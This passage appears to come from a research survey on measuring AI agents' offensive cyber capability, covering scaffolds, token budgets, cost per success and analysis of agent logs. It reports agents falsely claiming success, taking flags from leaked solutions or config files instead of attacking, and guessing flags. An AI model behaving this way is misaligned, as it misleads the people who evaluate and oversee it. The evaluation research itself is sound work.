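Bouchari and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. It solved 19 puzzles too, but with only one run at each, while the GPT-5 agents had three. Claude Code succeeded in 63% of its runs, and the best purpose-built scaffold in 59%. The result shows that a general tool can perform well without being designed for hacking. It doesn't establish that Claude Code is the better scaffold, because Opus 4.5 may simply be a stronger model than GPT-5. Claude Code can start helper agents, but it rarely did so and mostly read files and ran commands.

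All the stronger agents had trouble with the same kinds of puzzle, including race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of requests, and flaws in an application's business rules. These failures appeared across two models and four scaffolds, which points to missing skills more than to weaknesses in any one scaffold.

In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, the organisation that publishes time horizons, compared those two commercial scaffolds with its default scaffolds on its own tasks, only some of which involve security. Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a longer time horizon than the defaults when running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One default is the plain ReAct loop, and the other, Triframe, adds an adviser that the agent consults before every action. The finding suggests that the commercial scaffolds give their companies' models little advantage on these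 tasks. It doesn't show that any scaffold would perform as well, because METR's defaults already worked well.

ARTEMIS is a purpose-built scaffold that researchers tested on a real organisation's network alongside professional security testers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that it compared favourably with the professionals at a fraction of their cost. The network was more realistic than a simulated one, but the sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, while most such tests last one to two weeks. The organisation's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The researchers left it to future work to vary the scaffold and the model separately, so the trial does not show how much the scaffold contributed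 to the system's performance.

### What the task tells the agent

An evaluator can also change a score without touching the model or the scaffold, by giving the agent more information. *CyberGym* (2025) makes this an explicit part of the test. In each task, the agent must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a real program but not the repaired one. There are four levels of help:

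| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable source code |
| 1 | The code and a written description of the flaw |
| 2 | Level 1, plus details of where a known input crashes the program |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the developers' fix |

Level 1 is CyberGym's main test. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) also uses it, because it resembles the position of a developer who must reproduce a fault from a bug report, while the two higher levels reveal part of the solution. Level 0 is closer to searching for unknown flaws. A high score at level 1 is therefore evidence that an agent can reproduce a known flaw, but weaker evidence that it can find a new one. ExploitBench resembles level 3 because it gives agents both a description and the fix, but its goal of taking control of the program is much harder.

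Liu and colleagues adapted these levels for the hints in AgentCyberRange. The full set of hints raised GPT-5.5's score on the simulated networks by nearly 15 points. This is more than the 9.5 points gained by switching to Kali Linux, although the tests and models differ. Comparisons between published scores can therefore be misleading if the agents received different information.

How well recent models perform still depends on what they can find in their environment. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tests agents, including Claude Opus 5, on office tasks in a simulated company. The agents scored higher in an environment built around the task than in the full company. In the full company, they failed to reach the necessary evidence in 175 of the checks on their work, compared with 63 in the task-specific environment. After the researchers adjusted for this, the pass rates were about the same, at 78.4%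 and 76.9%. A hacking test that supplies only the relevant files might similarly overstate how well an agent would do in a large network, where it must find them first.

### Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains between weak and strong models. In the ability model that CAISI uses, a scaffold that adds an amount $g$ to a model's ability gives a success rate of

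$$p' = \sigma(\theta + g - \delta)$$

which multiplies the odds of success by $e^g$. Suppose a scaffold doubles the odds for every model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time rises to 9.5%, one at 50% rises to 67%, and one at 95% rises to 97%. The scaffold helps all three equally on this scale, yet the middle model appears to gain most. As a model approaches 100% on a benchmark, the scaffold's effect seems to vanish even if the help is as good as before.

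The next table shows several of the results as changes in odds. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the Cybench results are the best of three attempts, the Incalmo results count any success in five trials, and only the GPT-5 row counts individual runs.

| Model | Change | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Pseudoterminal, Cybench | 7 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 0.5 |
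| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pseudoterminal, Cybench | 7 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Incalmo, company networks | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 | About 150 |
| GPT-5 | Planner and evaluator, web puzzles | 45 of 90 | 53 of 90 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Map and weakness details, AgentCyberRange | 31.7% | 46.3% | 1.9 |

For comparison, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the simplest of Bouchari and colleagues' scaffolds roughly quadrupled the odds of solving a puzzle at least once. The scaffolds that only reorganised the model's work had much smaller effects. Incalmo is a separate case because it supplies working exploits.

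The table can't show a trend over time, since each row uses different tasks and a different change. Testing for a trend would require running the same two scaffolds on the same tasks with several generations of models. The Incalmo work comes closest to this. With a plain command line, Sonnet 3.5 could barely begin the Equifax attack, Sonnet 4 took data from one database, and Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in two of five trials. The benefit of the Incalmo toolkit has therefore shrunk on the Equifax network, though it remains large on others.

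But newer models also face harder tests, where other kinds of help matter. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 got further with Lee and Brumley's reminders, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained even more from Kang and colleagues' better management of long runs. Both are 2026 models. The evidence fits a pattern in which models stop needing particular aids but still benefit from new ones on the hardest current tasks.

### Which models gain most

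Weaker models gain most when software replaces a skill they lack. Singer and colleagues tested ten closed models with the Incalmo toolkit, from small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4, and each succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. The toolkit mattered more than model size on nine of the networks, where small models with Incalmo did better than larger models with a command line.

Extra tools and helpers are a less reliable way to improve weaker models. A pseudoterminal, a search engine or a team of helpers gives the model more decisions to make, and a model that makes them badly can perform worse than it would without the additions, as GPT-4o did on Cybench. The factorial study's results for mixed teams support this, since a strong planner did not make up for a weak executor.

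A model must also be able to follow the scaffold's instructions. Singer and colleagues tried several open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Llama 3 models. None could run commands correctly with the existing systems, and none produced meaningful results with Incalmo. Those models are now old. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, has since completed a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, so today's best open-weight models can operate a command line, and a toolkit like Incalmo might help them considerably.

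Such a toolkit could narrow the gap with closed models on networks with known flaws, because the strongest closed models need it less. It would narrow the gap less on ExploitBench, where the agent must write an exploit for a particular browser flaw and cannot take one from a library.

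## Experiments that change the token budget

Letting an agent work for longer can change its result even when the model, tools and task stay the same. Limits on tokens, turns, time or money are therefore part of the setup, because an agent that reaches one fails even if it could have finished with a higher limit. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied, and 69% did not report a token limit and 93% did not report a limit on turns.

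### Compaction in practice

A run with a large budget soon accumulates more text than the model can read at once, a limit called the context window. The scaffold therefore relies on compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary written by the model. The smallest context window among the models McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens, and compaction happened when a run's text passed 130,000 tokens.

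A budget of 50 million tokens includes the history that the agent rereads each turn as well as new text. An agent that reads 80,000 tokens per turn would use up the budget in about 625 turns. Compaction keeps that history short by summarizing it, but the agent loses any password or failed idea left out of the summary unless it saved that detail in a file.

### The joint study by AISI and Irregular

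*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular that AISI published in March 2026, provides the most direct evidence on how token budgets affect hacking. Each organisation tested models released before November 2025 and models released during that month on part of its private test set. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns and used a method similar to compaction.

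Larger token budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer models gained more. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, as progress on The Last Ones did in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens.

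A larger token budget doesn't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), substantially raising the token limit on Cybench tasks made a negligible difference for a model identified only as Model E, even though the model had reached its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. A stuck agent also uses up its budget, so reaching the limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure.

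### Budgets and the length of tasks

Low token limits reduce scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to the joint study, recorded the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. That minimum scaled with the time a skilled human would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

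A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. This can look like poor reliability, since success falls as tasks get longer in both cases. For the leading models, AISI estimated the 80% time horizon in hacking at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appeared faster at the higher budget, where the trend in time horizons over the preceding year was about 60% steeper.

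But a test can be too easy to show how much the strongest models gain from a larger token budget. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on the longest tasks in AISI's short suite with 2.5 million tokens that removing the limit would have made their time horizons impossible to estimate reliably.

### Coherence or skill

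AISI says that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they struggled to keep track of what they had done, recover from failures and plan far ahead. If so, the ability to work coherently over a long run depends at least partly on the model. The comparison between generations supports this, because the older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold.

AISI and Irregular cautioned, however, that they could not precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model. In compaction, for example, the scaffold decides when to summarise but the model writes the summary, so a model that writes poor summaries benefits less from the same scaffold. The samples were also too small to give precise success rates.

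Greater security skill could produce the same pattern as greater coherence, since a model that lacks an essential skill gains little from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models more closely on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks. Newer models solved more tasks in at least two of five attempts, succeeded more consistently on those tasks, and used fewer output tokens to solve them. The number of tasks solved and the consistency improved most on harder tasks. The newer models were therefore not just using more tokens, but either skill or coherence could explain each improvement.

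All ten models, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues counted even a gain of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement.

### One long run or several short ones

A better test of coherence is to compare one run of 50 million tokens with five fresh runs of 10 million. If the fresh runs do just as well, the agent gains nothing overall from continuing its earlier work. The logarithmic curve doesn't show whether it gains anything, because repeated independent attempts also tend to produce such a curve.

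McFadyen and colleagues made this kind of comparison on five benchmarks outside hacking. They counted a task as solved if any of the runs succeeded. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, splitting the budget across ten runs raised the average success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the rate rose from 67.3% to 70.1%. In both cases, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was near its maximum, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on TerminalBench with a single long run. This is some evidence that coherence has improved.

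*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to that improvement. The researchers gave four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning. At first, the agents improved faster than they would have by restarting and keeping the best result. After the first few compactions, they improved no faster than they would have by restarting, and often more slowly. On a problem about packing shapes, three medium-length runs did better than one long run or ten short ones with the same total budget. By the team's rating formula, the best result from the three runs would beat the long run's result about 82% of the time.

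These results may not carry over to network attacks. Starting over frees an agent from a bad plan, but on a cyber range the agent also loses all the passwords and access to machines it has gained.

### Cost per success

Budgets also determine what a success costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a spending limit $B$ on each run, it is

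$$C(B) = \frac{\bar c(B)}{p(B)}$$

where $\bar c(B)$ is the average cost of a run and $p(B)$ is the share of runs that succeed within the limit. On one cryptography challenge, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 each, so a success cost $224. On a harder challenge that involved moving between machines, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. A success rate of 2% sounds close to failure, but many attackers could afford $224.

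As the token limit rises from a very low level, the cost per success first falls, because runs that would have stopped just short of the goal now reach it. The cost later rises, because most runs still going have made a fatal mistake or met a problem they can't solve. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. The cost per success starts to rise when an extra success costs more than the average so far.

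On Irregular's harder challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, so failed runs accounted for about 99% of the spending. If every success had come within $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the cost per success to $240 or less.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) give an example of the rising part of the curve in *Beyond Success Rate*. They ran models on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then recalculated the results as if the limit had been $0.80. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the tasks at the lower limit and 86.4% at the higher one. Its average cost per solved task rose from $1.03 to $1.45, which works out to about $4.60 for each additional solution. The lower limit therefore yields more solutions per dollar, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should pay for the longer runs.

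The expense of long runs comes from repeating many tasks enough times to measure success rates well. Individual runs are not especially expensive. In the joint study, AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none reached $60.

### Repeated attempts with cheap models

If an open-weight model is much cheaper than a closed one, its user might make up for poor reliability by trying again. Prices that AISI published in July 2026 can be used to work out how far this could go. The table pairs each open-weight model with the closed model it matched on short tasks.

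| Models compared | Range run of 100 million tokens | Cost per task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

The price of one Opus 4.5 run buys fewer than two runs of GLM-5.2 but about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each run succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is

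$$P_k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

If DeepSeek V4 Pro finished The Last Ones in a hypothetical one run out of 100, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be $1-0.99^{71}$, or about 51%. If the model cannot pass one of the steps at all, $q$ is zero and 71 runs have no more chance of success than a single run.

AISI's ten runs per model are too few to tell these cases apart. An agent with a 1% success rate would fail all ten about 90% of the time. About 300 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success and would cost roughly $357 for the model, plus the cost of running the range. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, which is a low but useful rate. If its true rate is 10%, seven runs would give it a 52% chance of at least one success.

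Repeating an attack helps much less as attacks get longer. Under the compounding formula, an agent that finishes 1% of 32-step attacks has a step reliability of about 87%. On a 64-step attack with equally difficult steps, it would finish only one run in 10,000, and 71 runs would give it a 0.7% chance of succeeding at least once. A modest improvement in step reliability would help far more than a modest increase in runs.

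Repeated runs may also fail for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of breaking into 2% of networks and no chance against the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but if it makes 71 attempts on a randomly chosen network, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 2%, because the model probably can't break into that network at all.

The price advantage is uncertain too. AISI based its figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. Kassianik and colleagues used average prices from three providers and put DeepSeek V4 Pro at $3.78 per solved Cybench task, more than the $3.18 for Claude Opus 4.8. If DeepSeek's range runs cost ten times the advertised price, $85 would buy seven runs, and the chance of success in the example would drop from 51% to about 7%.

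On short tasks, a model can make up for less effective actions by taking more of them, if each one is cheap. With the $2.10 limit, DeepSeek V4 Flash used an average of 145 tool calls per attempt and solved 86% of Cybench, while GPT-5.5 used 21 calls and solved 94%. GPT-5.5 still cost less per solved task, at $1.16 against $1.45, because its greater efficiency outweighed DeepSeek's lower prices.

Newer closed models can change the comparison again. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run on Zero Energy, a much harder range than The Last Ones, used an estimated $50 in compute. With safeguards off, the model succeeded in every run it completed on Zero Energy, so its cost per success was the average cost of a run.

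On a real network, failed attempts can have consequences that the ranges leave out. Irregular notes that a failure may alert defenders, who can then strengthen the system or close the route the attacker was using. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance $d$ of ending the attack in this way. Even with unlimited money, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

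$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)d} = \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.1} \approx 9\%$$

Irregular therefore considers cost per success most useful for attackers who target many organisations and need to get into only a few. For an attack on one well-defended organisation, a high chance of success within the first few attempts may matter more than a low cost per success.

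## What the logs of failed and successful runs show

A success rate gives only the share of runs that reached the goal. Researchers can often learn why the others failed by reading the logs, which record the agent's commands, their output and the model's comments.

Some failures have little to do with hacking skill. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 logs of agents built on nine models attempting 71 CTF tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, declaring them unsolvable in about 30% of their messages. Two agents called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although the scaffold's instructions required a tool call on every turn.

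Faulty grading can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of METR tasks.

### How researchers read the logs

The most direct method is human coding. Researchers read failed runs, agree on a list of errors and label each run with the ones they see. They measure how well two coders agree with Cohen's kappa:

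$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most for rare errors. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether agents had nearly succeeded but failed to collect the final proof. The two agreed on 97% of runs, but kappa was only 0.65, because coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time anyway.

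Coding logs by hand is also slow. More than 15 researchers spent four months on about 1,500 logs for *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

A second method gives partial credit. Researchers divide a task into checkpoints, usually based on a published solution, and score a run by the share it reaches:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{C}{N}$$

where $C$ is the number of checkpoints reached and $N$ is the total. An agent that reaches five of six scores 0.83 even if it never completes the attack. The formula treats an easy checkpoint and a hard one as equal, and a published solution may describe only one of several possible routes.

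Researchers can also have a language model judge the logs. CAISI gives three models the log, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a detection if the average is at least 5. Keyword searches cost less but miss more. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) found that refusals were probably lowering scores on Cybench, but a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals worded differently.

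A model judge's accuracy is limited by the record it reads. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) used one model to summarise long logs and another to mark the checkpoints from the summaries. The best pair of models reached an average kappa of 0.72 with human raters, close to the 0.78 between the humans. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges agreed with the humans less often than chance would predict.

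### Partial progress on DeepRed

Al-Kaswan and colleagues used this method on DeepRed, their benchmark of ten CTF challenges. Each challenge is a complete virtual machine that the agent attacks from a separate Kali Linux machine. They tested ten models, five of them open-weight, with three runs per challenge and up to 60 steps per run.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35% of checkpoints on average. The open-weight MiniMax-M1 came second with 22%, and the open-weight Nemotron-3 Nano came last with 5%. The five open-weight models averaged 16% and the five closed ones 19%, but without GPT-5.1 Codex Max the closed average drops to 15%. The team left out expensive models, so these averages are weak evidence about the gap between the best closed and open-weight models.

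Agents did worst on Fuzzz (10%), where they must find hidden directories and recover a login key, and on Thirteen (13%), which involves disguised file names and a misconfigured file server. They did best on Whitedoor, Quick and SysAdmin (23% to 25%), where they break in through a website and then gain administrator rights. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that agents handle familiar attack patterns better than unusual clues. But agents reached only about 15% of the checkpoints on HelpDesk and Nexus, which follow the same familiar pattern.

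Most agents could use the tools on the Kali machine. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some gave up, while others kept repeating a failed command or started again from the beginning. The machine kept its files throughout the run, but the agents rarely saved intermediate results and so redid work. The team concluded that poor planning and memory limited the agents more than lack of knowledge did, but it did not count how often each problem occurred.

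### Failures that better tools can repair

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted failures by whether better tools would fix them. Two researchers classified 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five security-testing agents.

Forty-two percent of the failures were classed as repairable. In these runs, the agent typically described the right attack but could not carry it out because it lacked a program or some piece of knowledge, mistyped a command, or misread the output. The other 58% were persistent failures, in which the agent used its tools successfully but later went wrong, for example by forgetting a password, committing to one route too soon, exploring without ever attacking, or completing separate stages without linking them.

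The split between repairable and persistent failures depended heavily on the length of the attack. On XBOW, a set of 104 web-hacking tasks that typically take one to three steps, 68% of failures were repairable. On GOAD, a simulated Windows network where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, 79% were persistent. A sample with more long attacks would therefore have had an overall share of persistent failures above 58%.

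Deng and colleagues then built an agent, PentestGPT v2, and added its components one at a time. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2.

| Agent | XBOW tasks solved | Single machines taken over | GOAD machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command line | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| With better tools and reference material | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| With a planner as well | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
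| With a database of findings as well | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

The planner estimates how difficult each route is and abandons those that keep failing. Better tools raised the XBOW score by 14 points but did not improve the GOAD result, as the division predicts. The GOAD evidence is weak, however, because the planner and the database each added only one machine. Both are also part of the scaffold, so some software improvements can fix "persistent" failures even though better tools do not.

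PentestGPT v2 still stopped after three failed attempts on a machine with an undocumented game protocol, because its planner could not distinguish unfamiliar problems from unsolvable ones.

Deng and colleagues also argue that stronger models alone will not eliminate persistent failures, though their own results show some improvement. Four of the five original agents took over no machines on GOAD with GPT-4o, but each took over at least one with GPT-5. Newer closed models have since completed much longer attacks on AISI's ranges.

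### Types of error

Yu and colleagues classified errors in more detail. They gave agents 20 tasks, each with a running server and the identifier of a publicly known flaw to exploit. They ran three agents, PentestGPT, PentestAgent and EnIGMA, with GPT-4.1 and then with GPT-5.1, for 360 runs in total. The table groups the errors from both studies into six types. Deng and colleagues' figures add up to 100%, but Yu and colleagues' may not, because one run could have several labels.

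| Error | Deng and colleagues, 200 failed runs | Yu and colleagues, 291 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 16%, including misread output | 81% failed to build a working exploit; 43% misidentified where or how the flaw applied |
| Misuse of tools | 26%, including missing tools | 40% used a tool wrongly; 56% relied on software or files that were not there |
| Lost track of state | 18% forgot findings; 12% failed to link stages | 67% repeated a mistake within the run |
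| Fixation and other poor choices of path | 16% committed too soon; 12% had the wrong balance of exploring and attacking | 56% drifted onto an unproductive path |
| Giving up early | No category | No category |
| False claims of success | No category | 50% accepted inadequate proof |

#### Missing knowledge and misuse of tools

In other logs, too, agents identify a flaw but can't exploit it. In Peng and colleagues' tests on a known flaw, about 57% of runs matched the target to the right public record but did not produce a working attack. Both teams describe this as difficulty in applying knowledge. But an agent can know that a flaw exists without knowing how to exploit it, so many of these failures could also count as a lack of security skill.

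More reference material does not reliably help. When Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six agents, three scored higher. Entries that did not match the target had led those three to try the wrong attacks.

Errors in using tools are easier to fix. Yu and colleagues recorded an agent that piped its results to a program that was not installed, and another that called a function that did not exist. A scaffold can prevent many such errors by listing the available software and checking commands before it runs them.

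#### Lost state and fixation

*Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes clear cases of lost state in VulnBot, another security-testing agent. VulnBot searched for the flag on its own machine instead of the target, and it overlooked a flag in the middle of a long output. Its failed runs used an average of about 33 of the 40 allowed rounds, so the round limit was not the main problem.

In other runs, the agent has the information it needs but does not use it. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in an early version of PentestGPT. On two machines it never fully compromised, it completed seven to nine of 14 subtasks. The team found fixation in all three stalled runs they examined. In one, the agent had found a file whose name was the password but tried the file's contents as the password, then spent about ten rounds guessing.

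The same team ran Claude Opus 5 three times on a longer target in a newer version of PentestGPT. It carried out 56 to 59 tasks per run without gaining access, and the final records of two runs contained no attempt to exploit anything. The model never repeated a task with the same objective, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the failures.

Lovelace and colleagues conclude that planning may limit agents more than memory does, while Deng and colleagues found that forgetting was common and that a database of findings helped. Both can be true because the studies used different models, scaffolds and targets. Lovelace and colleagues also tested a memory aid, which did not improve results. But they tested it only on machines that the agents could already take over without it, and in the newer version of PentestGPT the agents had forgotten nothing that the aid could restore.

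#### Giving up early and false claims of success

*MazeRunner* (2026) has a separate category for agents that find a workable route and then abandon it. A scaffold can sometimes fix this error simply by prompting the agent to continue, as on ExploitBench. Such a prompt will help less if the agent has run out of useful ideas.

False claims of success are common. Agents in Yu and colleagues' tests reported 132 successes, but only 69 were valid. Peng and colleagues found that eight of 13 agents reported a false flag on at least one challenge, and replacing the model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. An automatic grader rejects wrong flags in a CTF, but in a real attack the agent might stop before achieving anything, unless the scaffold checked its evidence separately.

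### Flags captured without an attack

Logs can also show that a score is too high. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding a solution or flag published online, and one in which o3 did. It found no such cases among the other models it checked, including DeepSeek's R1, though it may have missed some. Agents also found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. All the models CAISI checked tried to guess Cybench flags, but none succeeded.

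On CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a particular known flaw, some agents achieved the required effect without exploiting that flaw. GPT-4o, for example, was supposed to trigger a flaw that would make a server hang, but it overloaded the server instead. CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common.

#### Tracing each flag to its source

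*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to 1,435 attempts on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The six models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max). All ran in the D-CIPHER scaffold, with a limit of $3 per attempt.

For each run, the researchers located the flag's first appearance in the log and checked whether the agent had attacked the target before it. They sorted the 1,056 recovered flags into three groups:

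| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| Carried out an attack that revealed it | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as confirmed by human reviewers | 10.9% |
| Got it without a demonstrated attack or a valid derivation | 16.2% |

Most flags in the last group (151) were directly exposed, for example in a file that the agent could read. Only 17 came from memory or an outside source. The unsupported share ranged from 9% on CTFTiny to 31% on Cybench.

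Milner and colleagues found little difference between individual models, though they did not compare open-weight and closed models as groups. Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. The choice of model explained about 0.2% of the variation between runs, and the choice of benchmark about 3.7%. Shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between open-weight and closed models on these tasks. The stricter scores are sometimes too low, because they exclude flags that an agent validly worked out by reasoning.

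Some shortcuts may have come from faults in the test setup. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server, so it took the flag from the organisers' published solution. In another benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. The median model recovered flags in 36% of Cybench runs, compared with the 86% that Kassianik and colleagues measured for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

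Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the runs by judging whether a real attack had taken place. When security researchers checked 92 cases, they agreed with 93.5% of the models' verdicts that an attack was real and 86.7% of their verdicts that none had been demonstrated. On very easy challenges, even a human may be unable to tell an attack from a shortcut.

### How much is skill and how much is reliability

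Deng and colleagues' split between 42% and 58% is the closest thing in the logs to an overall answer, but it does not separate skill from reliability. Their repairable failures include both missing knowledge and careless commands that an agent might get right on another attempt, while the persistent ones include poor planning, which may reflect a skill the model lacks. The split does support the claim that losing track of the attack or choosing the wrong path accounts for a larger share of failures as attacks get longer.

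Yu and colleagues' figures don't give a split either, because most failed runs have several labels. An agent that repeats a failed exploit ten times may be stuck on one idea, or it may not know how to write a different exploit. GLM-5.2's stall around step 11 of The Last Ones is ambiguous in the same way. Coders also had trouble agreeing on the most common label, failure to build a working exploit. Its kappa in the initial sample was 0.59, the second-lowest of the nine labels.

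Changing the model gives some further evidence. Yu and colleagues' percentages can be converted into numbers of runs, out of 60 for each agent and model:

| Agent | Error | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent | Failed to build a working exploit | 48 | 38 |
| PentestAgent | Repeated a mistake within the run | 41 | 16 |
| PentestGPT | Failed to build a working exploit | 35 | 28 |
| PentestGPT | Repeated a mistake within the run | 29 | 37 |

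Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 reduced failures to build an exploit by about a fifth in both PentestAgent and PentestGPT. Repeated mistakes fell by more than half in PentestAgent but rose in PentestGPT, so this error depended on the combination of model and scaffold. EnIGMA's success rate barely changed, going from 21.7% to 20.0%.

The mix of failure types may be different for the strongest models of late 2026. Yu and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.1, and Deng and colleagues classified runs from agents that used GPT-5 and older or similar models. None of GPT-6 Astra's completed runs of Zero Energy failed, so they provided no failures to classify.

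## Security practitioners' trials of open-weight models

The claim that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model comes largely from security practitioners. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it, security companies and independent researchers tested whether cheaper models could find flaws like those Mythos had found. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey in which only about a quarter of academic papers on hacking with language models had tested local or small ones.

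Most of these trials test whether a model can find flaws in source code. Few test whether it can build an exploit, and none tests whether it can move through a network like AISI's ranges. Many of the testers sell security tools or training, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the scaffold matters.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

On ExploitBench, most models could trigger a known flaw but not use it to take control of the program. Finding a flaw is also a different skill from exploiting it.

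In 2026, the security company Forescout tested three closed and five open-weight models on finding flaws and, separately, on exploiting them. All eight found the flaws in two short programs. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 also built a working exploit for a simple practice program, but only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 exploited a harder one. The other three open-weight models found the flaw in the simple program but could only crash it. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks.

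Finding flaws was much harder in real software. Forescout gave each model five runs on an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages for Wi-Fi networks. Opus 4.6 found a flaw that would let an attacker run code in three of its runs, and Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 each did so in one run. Kimi K2.5, which had built both exploits, reported only false alarms in all five of its runs. A model that can exploit a flaw in a short program may still be unable to find one in a large codebase.

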